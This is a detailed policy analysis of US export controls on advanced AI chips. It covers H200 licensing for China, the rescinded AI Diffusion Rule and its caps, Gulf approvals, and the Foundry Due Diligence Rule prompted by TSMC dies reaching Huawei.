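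The policy does not extend to Chinese companies abroad. BIS can review Tencent's application for H200s in Shenzhen case by case, but it presumes denial if Tencent wants the same chips in Singapore. This seems to work against keeping the chips where American officials can inspect them. It makes more sense if the aim is to count them, because the 50 percent limit covers only shipments to China and Macau.

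### What BIS licensed and what arrived

In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting H200 production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the numbers public by using his powers under the export control statute to publish licensing records.

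Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The records cover Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. These four account for about 31 percent of the approved chips.

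BIS approved about 26 percent of the chips that companies asked for. Some applications for the other 74 percent may still have been pending rather than refused. The volume limit may explain part of the difference. To send 3.4 million chips to China under the 50 percent limit, the makers would have needed to deliver 6.8 million of the same models to American customers.

According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), all four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. BIS was free to approve them anyway, but the approvals show that two parts of the same government judged the same firms differently, or at least attached different consequences to them.

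Approval also did not mean delivery. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries in the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that he was including Hong Kong.

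By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was running its own case-by-case approvals for imports. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). If Kessler's testimony was accurate, nearly all of them must have arrived after mid-July.

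Shipping chips to Hong Kong may satisfy both governments' rules. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there can qualify for case-by-case review, while Beijing does not count them as having entered the mainland. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China had strictly limited H200 imports in favour of domestic chips. The small number of deliveries in the first half of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that American licensing was strict.

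### Maginfra and New Matrix

Default-deny licensing is supposed to make officials examine a buyer before the chips ship. New York Times reporters looked into some of the roughly two dozen Chinese firms that BIS had cleared to buy or handle H200s and found that two had no visible presence at their listed addresses.

One was Maginfra, the server maker that analysts link to Inspur. Its office appeared unused. The other was New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had approved to assemble H200s into servers. Its address, on the north-western edge of Beijing, was a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road or its founder. BIS put Wise Road, a private equity firm, on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told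 the Times they thought New Matrix might be a front. According to Times of AI, the company did not respond to the newspaper.

An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front. Firms sometimes register at one address and work at another, and a server assembler would need a factory more than an office. Neither company is on the Entity List, and the evidence linking them to Inspur and Wise Road comes from corporate records and analysts' opinions. BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks.

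Even so, licensing should catch an unlisted buyer with an unused office and apparent links to a listed firm more easily than a blacklist does. Officials could have refused the licence or demanded a site visit first. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, said she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* offers a possible explanation, citing three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

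The January conditions also depend on the Entity List. An exporter must confirm that no listed party is involved, and can do so truthfully if the buyer is a listed firm's subsidiary, successor or associate that BIS has not yet named. The congressional committee that published the licensing records alleged that some of Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with sales. This allegation, which is not a BIS finding, concerns the same weakness.

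### Five countries with a diversion risk

On 16 November 2026, as President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department announced it would extend the destination rule to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The requirement took effect on 19 November, the day Mast published records of BIS's approvals for China.

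The United States has no arms embargo on any of the five. BIS included them because chips sent there were more likely than usual to end up with forbidden users, as it explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In 2022, BIS restricted chips for China because it didn't want them used there, whereas its main concern with Malaysia is that chips sent there might be passed on to forbidden users.

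The exclusion for American buyers also depends on where a company is headquartered, but it exempts companies instead of restricting them. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence if the exporter files the required reports, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The difference has a security reason, since BIS can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in one of the fastest-growing markets for data centres.

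Like a list of risky firms, a list of risky countries can go out of date, because smugglers can move to a country that isn't on it. BIS has prepared for this. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, and BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls. Moving a data centre to another country takes much longer than registering a new company, so the list of countries should stay accurate for longer. But a smuggler who only needs a delivery address and a warehouse can move quickly.

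On the day of the announcement, a Singapore government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). The next day, two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). They neither endorsed the requirement nor asked Washington to withdraw it. Malaysia's trade ministry showed a similar wish to cooperate a week later by telling data centres to avoid the newly listed Megaspeed companies.

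The requirement took effect before the public could comment on it, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster reports that qualifying shipments already on their way were protected for 30 days.

### Proposals to put licensing into law

BIS made all of these changes by regulation and can reverse them the same way. Several members of Congress have tried to limit that freedom.

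A bipartisan group of senators introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act in December 2025. For 30 months, it would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those China could already buy, which would have ruled out the H200 policy. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put it into its version of the 2026 defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text. BIS pursues much the same goal with its January condition on delays to American orders.

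Mast's own bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would treat advanced chips more like weapons. Congress would get 30 days to review a proposed sale to China and could vote to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, a week after BIS published the H200 policy.

A statute would give exporters more certainty than they had in 2025, when a change of section number left them unsure whether a rule still applied. It would also be slower to correct, because Congress would have to amend any performance threshold in it as chips improved. BIS found after only a year that its first threshold didn't work.

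## Worldwide licensing with approved countries and approved buyers

Under the destination and headquarters rules, buyers in most of the world could order AI chips without a licence. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS reversed that default with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send a 3A090.a chip to any country, including Britain and Canada, but exempted certain countries, buyers and order sizes. No government has written a more complete default-deny system for chips. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply, but abandoned the rule two days before that date.

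### Why BIS wanted to license the whole world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why BIS adopted worldwide licensing. BIS had designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of chips from certain military and intelligence services. The new rule dealt with large numbers of chips in any country. Companies train the most advanced AI models on clusters of thousands of chips, and BIS expected clusters to become many times larger by the end of the decade. If BIS could decide where the largest clusters went, it could largely decide where companies trained the most powerful models.

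BIS also wanted to know where chips were going. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. The headquarters rule already covered those subsidiaries, but it relied on the seller to notice the Chinese parent. Under a worldwide requirement, officials would see a large order even if the seller had missed the Chinese parent.

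But BIS didn't want to stop the trade. It argued that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the result as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over other governments. Most of the rule's complexity comes from the exemptions this compromise required.

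### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

BIS exempted 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It said it chose places whose governments took steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

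A buyer in one of these countries needed no licence if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in the group or in the United States, so a German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify. The buyer also had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

For Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, BIS changed nothing. It still presumed denial, including for their companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

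Every other country fell into a middle group that ranged "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025) and included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Brazil. Buyers there could use an exception for small orders, apply for a licence within a national allocation, or become approved buyers with much larger allowances of their own.

### The caps in H100s

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips in question. At about 15,800 for each H100:

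number of H100s = cap in TPP ÷ 15,800

| Limit | TPP | H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation after a security agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National approved buyer, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National approved buyer, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
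| National approved buyer, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National approved buyer, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The country allocation was a three-year total, while the small-order allowance reset each January. The figures for a national approved buyer are the most it could have installed in one country at that date, including chips it already had. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the same final ceiling of 320,000 chips.

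The caps limit total computing power, so they allow fewer chips as chips get faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country's allocation of 790 million TPP would cover only about 22,000 of them. An approved buyer's cap would have grown eightfold by 2027, but the country allocation would have stayed the same. BIS set the approved buyers' caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

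Chips below the 3A090.a threshold did not count toward a country's allocation. Rhodium Group gives the example of Nvidia's H20, which is slow at training models but good at running them. A country that had used up its allocation could still buy H20s.

### Approved buyers

BIS called its approved buyers "validated end users". Only companies from the United States or one of the 18 allies could get universal status, which let them build data centres in many countries under one authorisation. National status required a separate authorisation for each country, and companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries could apply for it. It was therefore the only option for a company from the middle group.

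A company with universal status could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in India and 250,000 in the middle group as a whole, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

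The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the other conditions in a supplement to its regulations. They went far beyond anything an ordinary exporter asks of a customer. An approved buyer had to:

- have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users, including joint research
- report ownership stakes and debts held by Chinese or listed parties, apart from very small holdings in some publicly traded companies
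- show that it did not depend on advanced chips or certain network equipment from Chinese suppliers
- meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services, and have an outside assessor certify this every year
- keep windows out of the server areas, and have either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response
- deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, its armed forces or a company on the Entity List
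- account for its chips, site by site, twice a year

The buyer also had to prevent uses such as unlawful surveillance and get BIS's permission before training the most advanced closed models outside the allied group.

BIS planned to assess foreign ownership, control or influence case by case, without a fixed percentage threshold. This test is easier to apply when the buyer has asked for approval and must disclose its records to get it.

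If an approved buyer broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide, and could also refuse it licences. A national approved buyer could lose its status even if it complied, because the status depended on an arrangement between its government and the US government that either side could cancel.

### An Indian company's options

Pune Compute is an invented data-centre company with Indian owners. Before the rule, it could have bought any number of H100s without a licence, unless its identity or plans triggered another control.

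Suppose it first wants 1,500 H100s. It can use the small-order exception if it buys directly from an exporter and certifies that its purchases from all sellers that year stay within the limit. No official has to approve the order, but the exporter sends BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. The exporter must also notify BIS of the shipment because the order exceeds 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These chips do not count towards India's allocation, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

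Pune Compute then wins a large customer and needs 10,000 more chips. The seller applies for a licence and attaches a firm purchase order. The order comes to 158 million TPP, a fifth of India's allocation through 2027. BIS presumes approval while enough of the allocation remains, and the licence normally lasts a year. Four more orders of that size would use up the allocation, and BIS would then refuse further licences.

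To reach 60,000 H100s, more than India's entire allocation, Pune Compute would have to become a national validated end user. It would need the security upgrades, an audit and an arrangement between the Indian and US governments. It would then no longer need a licence for each order, and by the end of 2026 it could have up to 270,000 H100s in India. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that purchases by an approved buyer no longer count towards the country's allocation, which leaves more of it for other Indian companies.

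Pune Compute might instead rent computing power from an American company with universal status. That company's chips would not count towards India's allocation either. If the American company owned the chips but Pune Compute ran the data centre, both companies would need approval.

A Chinese-owned company in Pune could not use the small-order exception or become an approved buyer, and BIS would presume denial of any licence application.

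### What its critics said

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. The exempt allies included ten of the European Union's 27 members but not the other 17, among them Poland and Portugal. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits.

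The limits on 17 EU members would have been hard to enforce, because companies routinely move equipment between member states, such as Germany and Poland, without customs checks. BIS's two criteria also don't make it obvious why Denmark qualified for an exemption and Poland did not. BIS could argue that the limits were generous, since the 17 countries had a combined allocation of about 850,000 H100s, not counting chips for approved buyers. The Carnegie Endowment recommended exempting the whole EU, along with Israel and Switzerland, arguing that the limits would do serious diplomatic damage and that the risk of smuggling was low.

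India and Israel also complained about being placed in the middle group, the Carnegie Endowment reports. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* criticises the allocation for being the same for India as for the Solomon Islands. A uniform allocation makes sense as a security limit, though little sense as a way to divide a market, because BIS wanted to stop any country in the middle group from building a frontier-scale cluster, and a cluster of a given size can train the same model in either place. But thousands of Indian companies would have had to share an allocation that a single large data centre could exhaust.

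India could have negotiated a larger allocation. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, explains that countries in the middle group could do so by bringing their security and export controls closer to those of the United States. BIS offered to double the allocation of a country that gave assurances of such changes, but it did not say how a country could join the exempt allies. A government could therefore make all the changes Washington asked for and remain in the middle group.

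Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would restrict technology already common in gaming PCs while doing nothing for American security. The point about gaming was weak, because BIS had extended another licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every country except the embargoed ones and their companies. Nvidia's more serious complaint was that the US government would decide how many of its main products it could sell in most of the world.

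Oracle, which rents out computing power, warned that the rule would hand much of the foreign market to Chinese suppliers. It also had a competitive reason to object. According to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), the rule arguably made it easier for a few trusted American companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon) to deploy chips abroad. The limits were percentages of each company's chips, which favoured larger companies. A company with two million H100s could put 140,000 in Malaysia, while one with 200,000 could put only 14,000 there.

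The Carnegie Endowment thought the 7 percent limit added little security beyond the 25 percent limit and the other conditions. But it had some value, because without it the company with a million H100s could have put 250,000 of them in a single Gulf state. BIS would not have let a local approved buyer install that many until the end of 2026.

Other critics agreed with Oracle about China. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argues that the rule was very unlikely to work and might backfire. A country that cannot count on American chips has a reason to look for others, and its orders would help Chinese chipmakers improve. However, Chinese chipmakers were struggling to meet demand at home in 2025, and buyers could still get unlimited H20s from Nvidia. The worry was better founded for the late 2020s, when Chinese companies might have had more chips to sell and the flat country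 allocation would have seemed smaller.

The ban on dependence on Chinese chips gave an ambitious data-centre company a reason to stay with American suppliers. But a company that had already bought a lot of Huawei equipment might have decided that approval was not worth the cost of replacing it.

### Could BIS have run it?

Small orders were the easiest part of the system to abuse. The cap applied to each buyer, so ten shell companies could have bought a combined 17,000 H100s a year without a licence. CSIS describes how a buyer that had used up its allowance could order through another company. The exporter would see only the second company's certificate, and BIS would rely on what buyers reported about themselves. The Carnegie Endowment proposed cutting the threshold to about 300 H100s, which would have reduced the ten companies' total to about 3,000.

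The gap was still smaller than the previous one. In most middle-group countries, a single shell company with no visible Chinese parent had been able to buy as many chips as it could afford.

CSIS also saw problems with the country allocations. An exporter negotiating a sale could not be sure that the allocation would still have room by the time it signed the contract, so companies had a reason to apply early with provisional orders. If two applications arrived together and there was room for only one, BIS would have to choose which company got the chips, and it had published no method for choosing.

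Some respondents wanted to keep the rule anyway. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic asked the Trump administration to preserve and strengthen it, calling it essential to competing with China and stopping smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so it had less to lose from the rule than Nvidia. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's aims but warned about its complexity and urged officials to write only rules they could enforce.

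### A rule that nobody had to follow

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement officials to ignore the requirements due to take effect on 15 May and said a replacement would follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused the confusion over the headquarters rule. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the worldwide licence requirement and the caps, and stated that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. BIS kept an exception for companies that make, develop or store the chips outside the embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

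Nobody can therefore measure the rule's effect on smuggling, Nvidia's sales or demand for Chinese chips. The four months before the compliance date do not help much. Some buyers may have ordered early to beat the caps, but those orders are hard to distinguish from the rapid growth in chip sales that was already under way.

The rule might have stopped Aolani's later purchase of about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. At the B200's rating, those chips total about 1.3 billion TPP, well over Malaysia's entire three-year allocation. Buying that many in one year through the small-order exception would have taken nearly 50 companies. Aolani would have needed approved status, which came with reporting to BIS and limits on training models for Chinese customers. This assumes that the companies would have obeyed the rule and that BIS would not have agreed to a larger allocation.

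The Carnegie Endowment predicted that if BIS withdrew the rule and controlled only the current smuggling hotspots, smugglers would move, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia, or Latin America, and BIS would have to keep adding countries. Eighteen months later, BIS listed Brazil among five countries with a high risk of diversion. This fits the prediction, although BIS assessed the risk and did not measure actual smuggling.

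### Approvals in the Gulf

Sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had needed a licence since October 2023, and they still did after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. The rule would have given each country an allocation and a published way to exceed it. Without the rule, each large sale depended on a separate decision.

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS made its announcement. Later that week, the United States and the UAE announced plans for the Emirati company G42 to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of power. The UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

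A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of over 1.1 billion. Either approval would have exceeded the 790 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule allowed a country through ordinary licences over three years. To buy that many under the rule, G42 would have needed approved status or a larger allocation for the UAE.

The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish those requirements or explain why it chose 35,000. BIS did publish its conditions for H200 sales to China.

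In practice, G42 and Humain are the only two known members of an approved list whose entry requirements are not public. The private terms may be tougher than the Diffusion Rule's, since officials can write conditions for a particular building and its owners. Secrecy can also help officials, because evaders can use a published cap to work out how much to order at a time. But outsiders can't check whether the two companies had to meet the same standard, and a third company can't know what it would have to offer.

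It is also unclear what Washington got in return. The Carnegie Endowment had urged Washington to make Gulf governments stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres, which brings in money but doesn't reduce the risk of diversion.

Negotiating separately with each country also takes time. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Biden administration spent months helping to broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, and failed to reach a wider agreement with the UAE. Carnegie doubted that the State and Commerce departments had enough staff to negotiate with dozens of countries. The departments have avoided that problem so far mainly because most countries in the old middle group no longer need licences for their chips.

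### The American AI exports programme

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Groups of companies could propose packages for foreign customers, and the government would support the ones it selected. The department now calls the programme American SI Exports. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office that will be the main national gateway for these sales.

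In November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The chosen consortia get priority when officials review their exports, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The State Department started its own scheme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

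This public list names sellers, whereas the Diffusion Rule's validated end users were buyers. A sale by a consortium member still requires a license, but the application moves up the queue, which is valuable when a customer is waiting for thousands of chips that a faster model will soon replace. Officials have to decide whether the foreign buyer is safe even when a well-known American company leads the sale.

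*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. When a deal would have gone ahead anyway, Washington gives up little by supporting it but also gains little influence over the buyer. The Diffusion Rule gave the government more leverage because buyers who wanted large numbers of chips had to accept its security conditions.

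Most countries prefer the present arrangement because their companies can usually buy chips without asking for permission. India is not among the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, so Pune Compute could order 60,000 H100s without a licence, as long as it did not plan to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But the Secretary of Commerce can add India to the list at any time. Pune Compute would then need a licence, and the regulations no longer contain the caps it could have used to estimate how many chips it would get.

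## Approved chip designers at the foundry

BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on 16 January 2025, a day after the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but chip factories appear to have followed the foundry rule since it took effect. The foundry rule applies before a finished chip reaches any buyer, and its approved list consists mainly of chip designers.

Most chip designers do not own factories. They send a design to a foundry such as TSMC, which makes the dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits). The foundry or a specialist packager then mounts one or more dies in a finished chip.

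### The dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. Huawei's Entity List restrictions had covered foreign-made chips since 2020. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*

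Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time. The company said on its website that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. That is hard to reconcile with the discovery, because a die has to be designed for the processor it goes into, so Huawei is unlikely to have picked up one of Sophgo's own products by chance.

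In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a Huawei front company and says it obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024. He values the wafers at roughly $500 million. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

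Entity listing failed here, but so did default-deny licensing, since the China-wide licence requirement already applied to Sophgo. The committee chairman says companies could get around that requirement by lying to the foundry about a chip's specifications. The foundry gets those specifications from its customer, whereas a distributor selling H100s can look up their speed on Nvidia's datasheet.

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the threshold. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and BIS says a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer could also order modest dies and have another company package them into a much more powerful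 chip.

### Presumed to be an AI chip

Under the 2025 rule, the foundry can no longer rely on what an unknown customer says about a chip. It must presume that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption covers processors for phones, cars and network equipment as well as AI chips. Packagers must presume the same, but anyone further down the supply chain need not.

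A foundry or packager that cannot rebut the presumption has to follow every licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. The January 2025 text gives three ways to rebut it:

- An approved or authorised designer states the chip's total processing performance and performance density, and they fall below the 3A090.a thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
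- An approved packager packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no separate figure for 2028. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

The foundry does not have to count the transistors. For each die, it can use:

approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area

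The first figure is the maximum number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. For TSMC's 7-nanometre process it is roughly 90 million, so a 300-square-millimetre die counts as 27 billion transistors and passes. Two of these dies in one package count as 54 billion and fail. The formula tends to overestimate because few designs are packed that tightly throughout. In borderline cases the foundry can estimate the real number from the design file.

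If the rule had been in force in 2023, Sophgo could not have placed its order as an approved or authorised designer, because it is a Chinese company. The committee chairman describes the risky exports as unpackaged dies, so TSMC could not have used the route for chips it packages itself. TSMC would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial, unless the dies went to an approved packager and passed the transistor test.

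### Who is on the list

BIS started with 33 approved designers. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and less obvious firms such as Boeing and Tesla. The others include MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony from Japan and NXP from the Netherlands. BIS separately listed 24 approved packagers, including TSMC and Samsung.

Approval also helps companies whose products really are AI chips. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that a foundry can use the licence exception for chip manufacturing to ship 3A090.a dies only if an approved or authorised company designed them. The exception remained in force after the Diffusion Rule ended.

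To join the list, a designer emails BIS a request that describes its owners, its subsidiaries and any dealings with governments or armed forces. The designer must also describe the advanced chips it expects to design and their intended uses, and agree to inspections by US officials. The End-User Review Committee, which also runs the Entity List, decides. It considers the designer's compliance record and how good its home country's export controls are. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement, and the designer can apply again.

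BIS also created a temporary status for companies it had not yet vetted. To count as authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of several dozen other countries, mostly members of multilateral export control agreements. It must not be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent there, and it must agree to let the foundry report on it.

The foundry sends BIS these reports every quarter, with the names and quantities of any chips that fall under 3A090.a or are presumed to. It also fills in a form with 21 questions about the designer. Some cover basic facts, such as whether the company has a website and a valid address. Others check for signs of a front company, such as an order too large for the firm's size, payments from an unrelated country, or managers who overlap with a listed firm. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. Foundries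 do not have to file these reports on approved designers.

The temporary status was due to end for most companies on 13 April 2026. On 7 April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. Designers that apply by then can remain authorised for 180 days after applying, so one that applies on the last day has until late June 2027 to win approval.

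### What changed in November 2026

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule required foundries to treat an unverified chip as 3A090.a, but the worldwide licence requirement for such chips came from the Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a foundry could have argued that it no longer needed a licence to send these chips to an unapproved designer outside China. In August 2026 the committee chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to close this gap, either through guidance or through a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers.

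The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule removed the worldwide license requirement, and the bureau's summary includes no separate requirement for foundries. Treating a chip as 3A090.a therefore matters mainly where the destination rule or the headquarters rule applies.

But BIS made the presumption much harder to overcome for designers in restricted places. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), in South Korea's Electronic Times (전자신문), reports that foundries and packagers can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Those groups include China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In these cases, the presumption can be overcome only through approved or authorised status.

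The newspaper says BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in South-East Asia and splitting an AI chip's design into pieces small enough to pass the transistor test. Under the January 2025 version, a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea could have made those pieces without a licence.

Suppose a locally owned company in Penang, Malaysia, designs a security camera chip with 8 billion transistors. Until November, TSMC could package the chip, attest to the transistor count and ship it. Malaysia is not among the countries whose designers can be authorised, so the company now needs BIS approval. Without that approval, TSMC needs a licence to send the chip to Malaysia.

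A Shanghai company with the same chip is worse off because it cannot apply for approval. CSIS had advised Chinese designers in 2025 to use approved packagers from outside China, and that route has now closed. If Electronic Times has described the change correctly, every advanced logic chip a Chinese company orders from TSMC now counts as an AI chip, even one for a phone or a car, and BIS presumes denial for shipments from Taiwan to China. This would be a much broader restriction than the performance threshold suggests.

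### Why a list is easier to run here

Very few foundries can make chips this advanced, so BIS can collect information about many designers from a handful of companies. When BIS tried to control buyers through the Diffusion Rule, the relevant organizations included every cloud provider, university and start-up that might want a server.

It is also harder to fake a chip designer than a chip buyer. A shell company can order 500 H100s a few months after registering, but a new foundry customer has to supply a working chip design, which normally takes years and a lot of money to develop. The Sophgo case shows that a front can get around this by submitting someone else's design. Even then, the foundry deals with the same customer through testing, production and repeat orders, so it has time to ask questions.

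The foundry also knows some important physical facts whatever the customer says, such as which process it used and how large the die is. The seller of an H100 server, by contrast, cannot tell from the hardware who will use it next year.

Most of the trade can also continue as before. BIS says that designers in the countries eligible for authorised status account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year.

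The list still depends on trusting approved designers, because a foundry can accept their own figures for a chip's performance. Some of them, such as Broadcom and Marvell, also design chips for other firms, so the list relies heavily on how well they know their clients.

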